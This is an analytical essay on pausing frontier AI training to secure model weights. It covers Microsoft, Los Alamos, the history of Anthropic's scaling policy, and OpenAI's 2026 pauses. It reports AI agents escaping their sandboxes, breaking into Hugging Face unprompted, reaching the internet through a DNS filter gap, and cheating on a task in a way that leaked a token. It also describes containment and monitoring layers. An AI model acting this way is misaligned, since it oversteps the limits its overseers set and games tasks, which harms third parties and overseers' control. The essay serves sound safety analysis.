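Microsoft's task was easier to define than Los Alamos's, because a developer can review a file and sign for it, whereas no one can certify in the same way that a laboratory now takes its rules seriously. Securing weights includes work like Microsoft's, such as deleting spare copies and reviewing code, and work closer to what Los Alamos attempted, such as getting researchers to stop working around controls. A pause gives people time to review code, but it may do little to make them follow rules they consider pointless.

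The two organisations also had different reasons to keep working on security. Gates feared losing customers. At Los Alamos, the government paid nearly all of the cost, and the $5.8 million cut in the fee was small compared with even the lowest estimate of that cost. AI companies have customers to lose, but much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people, so the commercial pressure to protect weights is probably weaker than the pressure to secure Windows was.

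Los Alamos had a much stricter test for resuming work than Microsoft did. Federal officials had to approve every activity above low risk, whereas Microsoft set its own criteria and judged when it had met them. Yet Microsoft's improvements seem to have lasted longer. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a demanding test at the end of a stoppage is not enough. Microsoft repeated its final review for each major product, so a team whose standards slipped would face another review at the next release. Los Alamos mostly had to pass once, and in 2008 GAO still found weaknesses in how it checked that staff had completed corrective actions. For an AI lab, the equivalent of Microsoft's process would be an independent security review before every large training run as well as at the end of a pause.

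Microsoft's overrun also shows the risk of a pause of fixed length. The company had senior support, a trial run on .NET and full control of its own code, but still needed nearly twice the time it had planned. If the halt had ended automatically after 30 days, the engineers would have gone back to adding features with about half the review done.

### How far the comparison holds

Microsoft was hardening a product it sold, whereas an AI lab has to protect a secret on its own premises, and much of that work doesn't involve reviewing code. Microsoft could also use thousands of ordinary engineers who, after a short course, could examine code they already knew. Specialists in defending against state attackers are much scarcer, so an AI lab that moved its whole staff to security would gain less per person.

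Neither organisation risked much by stopping. Microsoft had near-monopoly profits, and most Windows customers could not easily switch to another system if a new version was a few months late. Los Alamos kept its government funding, and no competitor could take over its weapons work during the stoppage. By contrast, a frontier lab that stopped alone for two months could lose much of its lead.

The aims were different too, because neither organisation was trying to keep out the most capable states by a given date. Microsoft wanted fewer flaws for worms and other attackers to exploit. Los Alamos has to guard against foreign intelligence services, but its stand-down covered laser safety and toxic fumes as well as secrets, and the laboratory didn't have to reach a set level of protection against any particular attacker. Their experience is therefore better evidence about the measures RAND thought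 companies could mostly complete within a year than about SL5.

Both stoppages also consisted mainly of training, reviews and stocktaking, which adding people can speed up, so they are little guide to measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. Los Alamos did face a small version of that constraint. Officials wanted to get below 5,000 classified disks and drives, but first had to expand the laboratory's classified network to hold the information. After ten months of stand-down, the laboratory still had 20,000. GAO's 2008 report put the number at just over 4,300.

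## Anthropic's promise to stop training if security fell short

Microsoft and Los Alamos stopped work after something had gone wrong. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop earlier, by pausing training if its security fell behind its models' abilities, until security caught up. Anthropic met the first standard it had set itself, and narrowed that standard in the month it took effect. By its own account, its models had not yet reached the harder levels when it withdrew the general promise in February 2026.

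### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The policy's structure is loosely based on American biosafety rules, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a capability threshold with the precautions required for models that pass it. The ASLs are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, although Anthropic consulted the people who wrote the RAND report about the security measures.

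Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal it, and expensive for states to do so. If it could not, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

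To leave a safety margin, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a sixth of the level it considered dangerous, and it would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A model just under the trigger would be tested again at four times the effective compute, still a third below the danger level. If a test triggered before the security was ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

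The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, to spend the pause on security and other safeguards, and to let customers keep using the models they already had. It only sketched the security standard for ASL-4, under which theft would be prohibitively costly for a state even with help from many employees and the model itself. It expected meeting that standard to take "multiple years of advance planning". Anthropic therefore knew in 2023 that the hardest work would have to begin before a pause.

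### Meeting the first standard

Later versions kept the promise and made it more specific. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would compare any model in training with the one that needed ASL-3 security, and stop training if the new model was at least as capable and the security was not in place. Until it was, a finished model that needed ASL-3 security had to be kept in an isolated network or somewhere equally safe. If that wasn't possible, Anthropic would delete the weights. The company expected roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on ASL-3 security.

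Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule this out. After the previous model, it had decided to prepare early so that it would be ready and could start finding faults in its system sooner. The security measures included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on staff computers, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

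The promise seems to have led to security work without causing a pause. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an internal "forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, and judged that the company had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's own account, and the weights were valuable enough to justify some of the work even without the promise. But engineers plausibly finish security work sooner when a launch depends on it.

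### Which thieves counted

The standard had meanwhile become narrower. The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised to make theft expensive for states. The October 2024 version excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the month of the activation, excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as any insider who has or can request access to systems that process the weights.

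Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. It associated ASL-3 with the danger that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It judged that employees added little risk because few of them could steal the weights. For the other ASL-3 threshold, automating the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model, which doesn't require theft.

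The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about numbers is weak, because a single employee who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unguarded copy. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, who are the people best placed to steal a model. After May 2025, a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3 on insiders.

The wording also caused a dispute over data centres. Claude runs on machines owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, some of which compete with Anthropic in AI. While version 2.2 was in force, an outside critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The standard covers corporate espionage, and a senior executive at a cloud company could have someone open a server and read the weights out of its memory. The critic thought a mildly sophisticated team with free access to the hardware would succeed.

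The charge could fail if such people counted as insiders with access to systems that process the weights, whom the policy excluded. The critic estimated that the exclusion would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, many of them at other companies, rather than the 50 to 100 most readers had assumed. An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion was about people with authorised access to the weights, and that, as far as the employee knew, the company was well protected against people who could only reach the machines. The employee did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Another participant pointed out that Amazon's system gives its staff, however senior, no way to read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in it. The critic answered that this does not stop someone who attacks the hardware directly.

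The critic is probably right about the hardware, since commercial vendors don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. The theft itself seems fairly unlikely, because the executive would need accomplices and would risk an enormous business. But the critic was complaining about the promise. Two well-informed people, one of them on Anthropic's staff, could not agree on whom the standard covered. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the company met the standard.

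### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's own explanation is longer and more candid.

Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would show when a model needed more safeguards. When a model crossed one, the company would add those safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to do the same. In practice, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. By the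 time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading others.

Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little headway at the US federal level.

Anthropic also said the higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action, citing RAND's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

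The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds the most important argument, which is that the risk to the world depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

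As far as theft is concerned, the argument is sound when applied to a long pause by one company. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic had to give up binding promises about security itself. Anthropic could have committed a fixed share of its staff to reaching SL4 without stopping any training. The reference to RAND also slightly overstates the case, because RAND's doubt was about models connected to the internet, and the old policy's standard at ASL-4 was protection against states, not SL5. Every leading company can also reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that all of them pause.

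The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no lab's safety promises are worth anything. This seems too harsh about the years before 2026, when the promise had some effect, but it is a fair warning about relying on a promise that the company can rewrite. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic specifically refused to treat rivals' conduct as an excuse, because another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the government to act.

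| Version | Weight security | If security was not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers, expensive for states | Pause training |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Strong protection against most attackers, but not against states that target Anthropic | Interim measures or deletion; no training of equally capable or better models |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, without insiders who can reach systems that process the weights | The same |
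| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep ASL-3; SL4 for stronger models only as advice to the whole industry | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

### What replaced it

Anthropic has replaced the general promise with published goals, and it grades itself on them. One was to start "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security. By 2 April Anthropic had started them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. These will be a better test, since starting a project is easy. Anthropic also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Each report must discuss where Anthropic's protections fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

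Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it cannot yet match them. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first case will be uncommon. One careless competitor with such a model rules out the second. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is roughly the situation that makes theft most likely.

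The second promise could become useful in a general pause. If independent inspectors had certified the other companies' security, Anthropic would have the evidence it asks for and would have to catch up before continuing. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases, as it clarified in April. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

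Other companies had promised less about weights to begin with. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which Anthropic counts among its policy's successes. But when Nevo wrote his proposal for a national security sprint, published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not stop organised criminals or insiders. Nevo found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have revised these plans since. If the gap persists, a thief who wants such a model has an obvious reason to target a competitor instead of Anthropic.

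### Why companies underinvest

Nevo's explanation is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when its security fails. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Suppose the theft of a model would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear 5%. A security programme that cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points would be worth $10 billion in total but only $500 million to the company. If the programme costs $2 billion, the company will not pay for it, even though the total benefit is five times the cost.

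Competition makes this worse. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. A company that spent a third of its budget on security would have about a quarter less for everything else than a rival with the same budget that spent a tenth. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons" and predicted in February 2024 that existing incentives might be enough for SL3, and for some companies perhaps SL4, but not for SL5. Anthropic's history fits the prediction so far. It did the work for the level that took 5% to 10% of its staff and stopped promising the levels above it. One company is weak evidence, but Anthropic had made the most specific promises.

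A pause lowers part of the cost. Suppose $400 million of the $2 billion in the example is direct spending, and the other $1.6 billion is the cost of falling behind as engineers leave product work and researchers wait for approvals. If rivals have also stopped, most of the $1.6 billion disappears and the programme is worth buying even for the company. If direct spending were $1 billion, the programme still would not be worth buying for the company. A pause therefore helps most with measures that need little direct spending but slow down work, such as cutting the number of people with access. It helps much less with a shielded data centre, which costs about the same whether or not anyone is racing, and which somebody else might have to pay for.

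A pause could also leave less money for security, which is funded by revenue and investment. Both may shrink if a company has no new model to offer. If a pause cut the company's budget by 40%, the share for security would have to rise from 10% to nearly 17% to keep spending level. But the company would save what it had planned to spend on training, and under Anthropic's 2023 plan it would have kept its existing customers. A short pause would probably leave enough money for security, but a long one might not, particularly if the company had borrowed on the expectation of rapid growth.

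Loss of urgency is a more serious problem. Anthropic's account suggests that security improved because a launch depended on it. If everybody knows that no launch is possible for a year, the security team loses its best argument for getting engineers now. The company can also use its staff to build products on existing models or to develop research ideas for when training resumes. Outsiders can't easily see that research, and moving a good researcher from it to security still reduces the company's future lead.

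### Fixed and conditional pauses

Whether a pause raises or lowers investment may depend mostly on what ends it. Suppose a company needs 24 months to finish its security work at its current level of effort, loses $500 million each month it cannot train, and can double its effort for an extra $200 million a month.

| Rule for ending the pause | Effort | Length | Total cost to the company | Security work done |
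|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | Present | 12 months | $6 billion | Half |
| After 12 months | Doubled | 12 months | $8.4 billion | All |
| When the work is done | Present | 24 months | $12 billion | All |
| When the work is done | Doubled | 12 months | $8.4 billion | All |

Doubling the effort costs the company $2.4 billion under the fixed rule, without bringing the restart closer, but saves it $3.6 billion under the conditional rule. The cost of waiting is normally an argument against security, but the condition makes it a reason to finish the security work. The condition also makes the next model depend on security again, an arrangement that seems to have worked for Anthropic before ASL-3. But if the company needs a building that takes 18 months, doubling the effort cannot end the pause after 12, and a company that sees this will spread the work out.

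If several companies pause, each could restart as soon as it passes, or all could wait for the last. Separate restarts give companies a strong incentive to become secure quickly, because the first to pass gains a lead. Meanwhile, the companies that haven't passed are not producing new weights to steal. If all must wait, a company that works hard mostly benefits its rivals, and one that has fallen behind in AI may be happy to take its time. Separate restarts therefore look better for security, but they would be harder to negotiate because a company that expects to pass last has little reason to sign.

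A fixed pause is simpler because nobody has to judge whether it may end. It may be enough for work that companies were going to do anyway and only needed time for. Anthropic's record suggests that the work up to ASL-3 fits this description, but that little beyond it does.

### Who decides that the condition is met

In the example, if a company keeps up its present effort but persuades the judge to accept half the work, it leaves the pause a year early and saves $6 billion. The company therefore has as much incentive to get the standard lowered as to meet it.

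Under its policy, Anthropic wrote the standard, assessed itself against it and could revise it. The board had to approve revisions and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. About once a year, an outside firm was to check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether the weights were safe. There is no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith, and each change came with a stated reason, some of them good. But most of the changes to weight security loosened the requirements, and if a pause ended when a company judged its own security adequate, the people making that judgement would have far more to gain from a favourable result.

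Paid auditors would be more independent, though they depend on the companies for business. To address this, Anthropic's 2026 rules for reviewers of its risk reports say that a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or rely entirely on companies like it for income. Individual reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also admits that no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. The reviewers comment on the company's reasoning and publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a training run.

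Government testers could do more. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and working employee credentials, and that any weaknesses they find be fixed quickly. But companies would have to trust the agencies with their most valuable secrets, and no foreign government would accept the CIA's word that an American lab had passed. If the pause rested on an agreement with China, each side would need a way to check the other's security without learning how to break in.

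Even ideal testers would need a long time to establish that a system is secure enough. Suppose the standard is that a top-priority operation must fail at least 85% of the time, and that the test attacks are independent and as good as real ones. Being 95% confident that the system meets this standard would require 19 failed attacks in a row, because a system that only just missed it would survive 19 attacks about 5% of the time. At one attack a quarter, that takes nearly five years. Several teams could work at once, but few are good enough, so a pause of a year or two would have to end on much weaker evidence.

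The alternative is to check for specific measures, such as the number of copies of the weights or the limit on outgoing data, which an inspector can verify in weeks. Anthropic moved away from lists of such measures in 2024, and more completely in 2026, when it called the lists "overly rigid" and chose to ask for a convincing argument that the risk is low. Lists do go out of date, and a company can meet every requirement and remain insecure. But Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in their ideas of good protection, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to hold rivals to the same standard.

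A list of requirements is probably the better starting point for deciding when to end a pause, with attacks by government testers to find what the list misses. The parties should agree on the list before the pause begins, while none of them knows who will find it hardest to meet, and any relaxation should apply only to later pauses. Someone other than the companies would have to control the list. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and the duty to approve the reviewers.

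## OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI never promised as much about security as Anthropic once did, but in 2026 it twice stopped some of its frontier training to improve its defences. Its main worry was that its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could escape the environments meant to confine them. Both pauses led to real security work within weeks, though most of it helps contain models and only part of it also protects against theft.

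### From July to October

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced for the test. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

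OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that the model did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

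On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and much other work waited until engineers had moved it to better-protected environments. OpenAI restarted in stages, as Los Alamos had, but it gave priority to safety and alignment research, whereas Los Alamos began with its least hazardous activities.

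The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent a question to a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system with further attacks of its own.

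OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. Most of the other models probably paused for less time, since OpenAI stopped them later than the first run. OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned a new one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

### What OpenAI built, and when

OpenAI announced several of its new measures weeks after training had resumed, so the pauses cannot take credit for all of them.

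| Measure | When OpenAI described it | Work done during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation, fewer shared services and fewer permanent access rights | 18 August | Partly; the work continued afterwards |
| Monitoring of more training and testing | 18 August | At least partly |
| Extra blocks on internet access in two independent layers | After the September pause | Yes |
| Written safety documentation before large runs | 28 September | Early guidelines only |
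| No live internet in frontier training, and tests of containment by OpenAI's own models | 23 October | Probably in part |
| A central system that halts models within 35 seconds | 9 November | Unclear |
| A safety review before each wider use | 18 November | Unclear |

The entry for internet access is based on KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which reports that OpenAI tightened its controls and barred internet access before it resumed training. The agent that escaped in September was already meant to be offline, so the main change was to enforce that rule and apply it to all frontier training.

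The most detailed account of the finished system is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Each training task runs in a sandbox, which limits what the model can access. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the task from the real one, and another boundary isolates the whole cluster of computers from the internet.

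OpenAI repeatedly has groups of its strongest models try to break through these layers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

Training gives a model so many attempts that even a defence that nearly always works can fail, so several layers are necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds a gap in any given layer in one task out of 1,000. A run of a million tasks would then produce about 1,000 escapes with a single layer, but only about one with two fully independent layers.

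The 35-second halt comes from a system called Control Room, which stops output at the servers that run the models. It therefore works even if researchers haven't built a stop button into their experiment. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models also stop if the system fails.

Safety cases are less far along. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

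OpenAI already had what it called a safety case when the September escape happened. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second was true. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

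Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. If that rule applied, the run should have stopped within about 50 minutes of the escape, but it took more than three times as long.

The September escape also suggests that a two-week pause can achieve only so much. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its network controls so that a single compromised task or service would not by itself open a way to the internet. Within five weeks, an agent got out through one gap in a filter. The new controls may not have reached that environment yet, since the migration was still under way. Either way, OpenAI had resumed some training before its containment was reliable, and it learned this when the containment failed in use.

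Still, OpenAI changed network rules, access rights and monitoring in weeks, which fits the view that extra effort improves procedures and software quickly. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. A company would be unlikely to accept such expense and delay in an ordinary month with a launch approaching.

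### Keeping a model in and keeping a thief out

An escaping model and a thief both need a route out of the network, and both benefit from accounts with more access than they should have. But the model starts inside a sandbox and has to work with whatever it finds there, while a state trying to steal weights can also go through staff, suppliers or the building itself.

The cuts to permanent access rights and shared services probably help most against both, because an intruder who takes over one account or machine can then reach fewer others, and possibly none that holds a complete copy of the weights.

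Taking training offline also helps, because it closes a direct path for copying terabytes of weights out and stops a model from reading instructions that an attacker has planted on a live web page during training. But it falls short of the air gap in the draft SL5 standard. Staff still have to bring code and data in and take finished models out, presumably using computers connected to the rest of the company. A state that controlled an employee's account could try the same routes.

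The attacks by OpenAI's own models test part of this, because they begin inside the sandbox, where malicious code would also begin if a state had hidden it in a software package. They can't test whether an employee would take a bribe.

Monitoring and Control Room do much less against theft. A thief who copies the weights doesn't run the model on OpenAI's computers, so the monitors have no reasoning to read and Control Room has no output to stop. These measures would matter if a state hijacked one of OpenAI's agents and used it to search for secrets. Once staff begin using a model, the monitors look especially for agents that send confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

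Speed of response matters for theft too. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy 1.1 terabytes in two and a half hours, more than half of a 2-terabyte model, but only about 0.2% of the model in 35 seconds. To limit theft this way, a lab needs to be able to cut off suspicious transfers as quickly as Control Room cuts off a model.

Containment can also prevent a model from accidentally helping a thief. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models, while trying to cheat on a mathematical task, published a researcher's token for GitHub, a code-storage service, in a public repository. A token works like a password, so anyone who found it could have used whatever access it gave.

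OpenAI relaxes the containment as a model nears release. The model stays in the sealed environment during research, but once employees start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. The company calls this a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. 日本時事新聞 describes tests for this stage that cover how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

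Preventing theft calls for nearly the opposite order. Protection of the weights should become stricter as training ends, because a finished model is worth more to a thief than a half-trained one. The draft SL5 standard would keep a model that can automate research inside a weight enclave even while employees use it. OpenAI could use a review before each wider use of a model to count the copies of its weights and check who can access them.

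### The weights themselves

OpenAI has stated only one change to how it protects its weights. Its 7 August post lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the stricter controls for its more capable models, but gives no details of where the weights are kept, how many copies exist or who holds the keys. Those details matter because encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive but does little against an intruder who controls the machine that decrypts them to run the model.

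Neither August post mentions closer vetting of employees or changes to buildings. 日本時事新聞's account of the November document doesn't mention these either, nor any new rules for storing weights. OpenAI may have done more than it has disclosed, since revealing how it stores weights could help thieves. But two months after the September pause ended, the Financial Times' sources put OpenAI no higher than SL3.

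Eleven days is too short to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip, so the absence of such projects from the pauses proves little, but the absence of quick measures is stronger evidence. While it was reorganising access to its research systems, OpenAI could have deleted spare copies of the weights or reduced the number of people with access to them. RAND listed both as urgent measures in 2024. If OpenAI did either, it would have had little reason to withhold that, because disclosing it gives an attacker almost no help.

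OpenAI probably chose which security work to do based on its conditions for restarting. In September, its models could not resume until the company had closed the gap and tested its containment, so its engineers did both. It had set no comparable condition about theft. This supports the idea that a conditional pause gets security work done, but it also suggests that the company will do little security work beyond what the conditions require.

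Theft became a more serious concern with Astra, the model behind the August slowdown, because a state that stole it would get a tool for breaking into well-protected systems. Astra's weights already existed when OpenAI paused, so stopping further training did not shorten the time they were exposed to theft. By late October, OpenAI had released Astra, and the computers that served it to customers also needed protection.

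Under a later OpenAI proposal for the industry, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits on capability. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, so theft does not come first in this plan either.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

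OpenAI presents 2026 as a warning that it acted on. It called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", published a technical report and stopped profitable work, which it says hurt its competitive position. The record partly supports this account. OpenAI disclosed the September escape and the failure of its own shutdown within about a week, and it paused more widely than the one faulty run required.

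OpenAI's critics think it should not have needed the warning. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A Senate investigation into the break-in was already under way. Stan (2026) connected the slow response in September with American lawmakers' push for AI "kill switches" in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

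The speed of the repairs supports the critics' case. If OpenAI could strengthen its isolation within weeks, it could probably have done so before it let models with reduced safeguards practise attacks. OpenAI conceded in the technical report that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its monitoring also missed problems for longer than the September case suggests. According to TechSpot, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that patient records were accessed.

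Outsiders examined the break-in more closely than the new safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the break-in. For the safeguards, OpenAI wrote in August only that it "intends" to involve external organisations. It does use outside testers before releasing its most capable models, but they test the models and don't try to break into the systems that store them.

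No outside test of the new containment seems to have been made public. An internal safety group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore set the conditions for ending the September pause and judged that it had met them. On 23 October, about three weeks after the pause ended, the public learned that training had resumed.

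## Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year followed escapes by its own agents and dealt mostly with containment. Anthropic's delay is the clearest case so far of a leading developer postponing a model to make it harder to steal.

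### From the September essay to the delay

Amodei had explained in September why he wanted to slow down, in the first of two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He changed his mind partly because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, as models increasingly helped to build their successors. The other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

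Both concerns are about losing control of AI, not about theft. Amodei's remedy was "pacing", which he distinguished from halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and speed limits, with government help where the law was an obstacle, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to using outside evaluators and had begun working with them by the time of the second essay.

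The second essay gave weight security a much larger role. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

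Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. By contrast, Nolan (2026) had reported in September that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

His denial of an incident does not rule out that a discovery prompted the delay, though there is no evidence that one did. Five days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. A company that knew its models could do this might well want better protection for its next model. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) mentions rumours of a cryptographic breakthrough on the day before the essay, but no sign that they were connected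 to the delay.

### The security work and the people moved to it

The most detailed account of the work is a TechCrunch report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic is fixing vulnerabilities, replacing outside software with its own, and setting up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running sensitive models. To improve alignment, it is also cleaning the data and practice tasks it uses in training.

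The restricted clusters resemble the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard, at least in purpose. The press accounts don't mention an air gap or a cap on outgoing data, or explain which models count as sensitive. Starting a training run on a restricted cluster is probably much easier than moving it there halfway through, which would be a good reason to delay the start of training instead of securing the model once it was finished.

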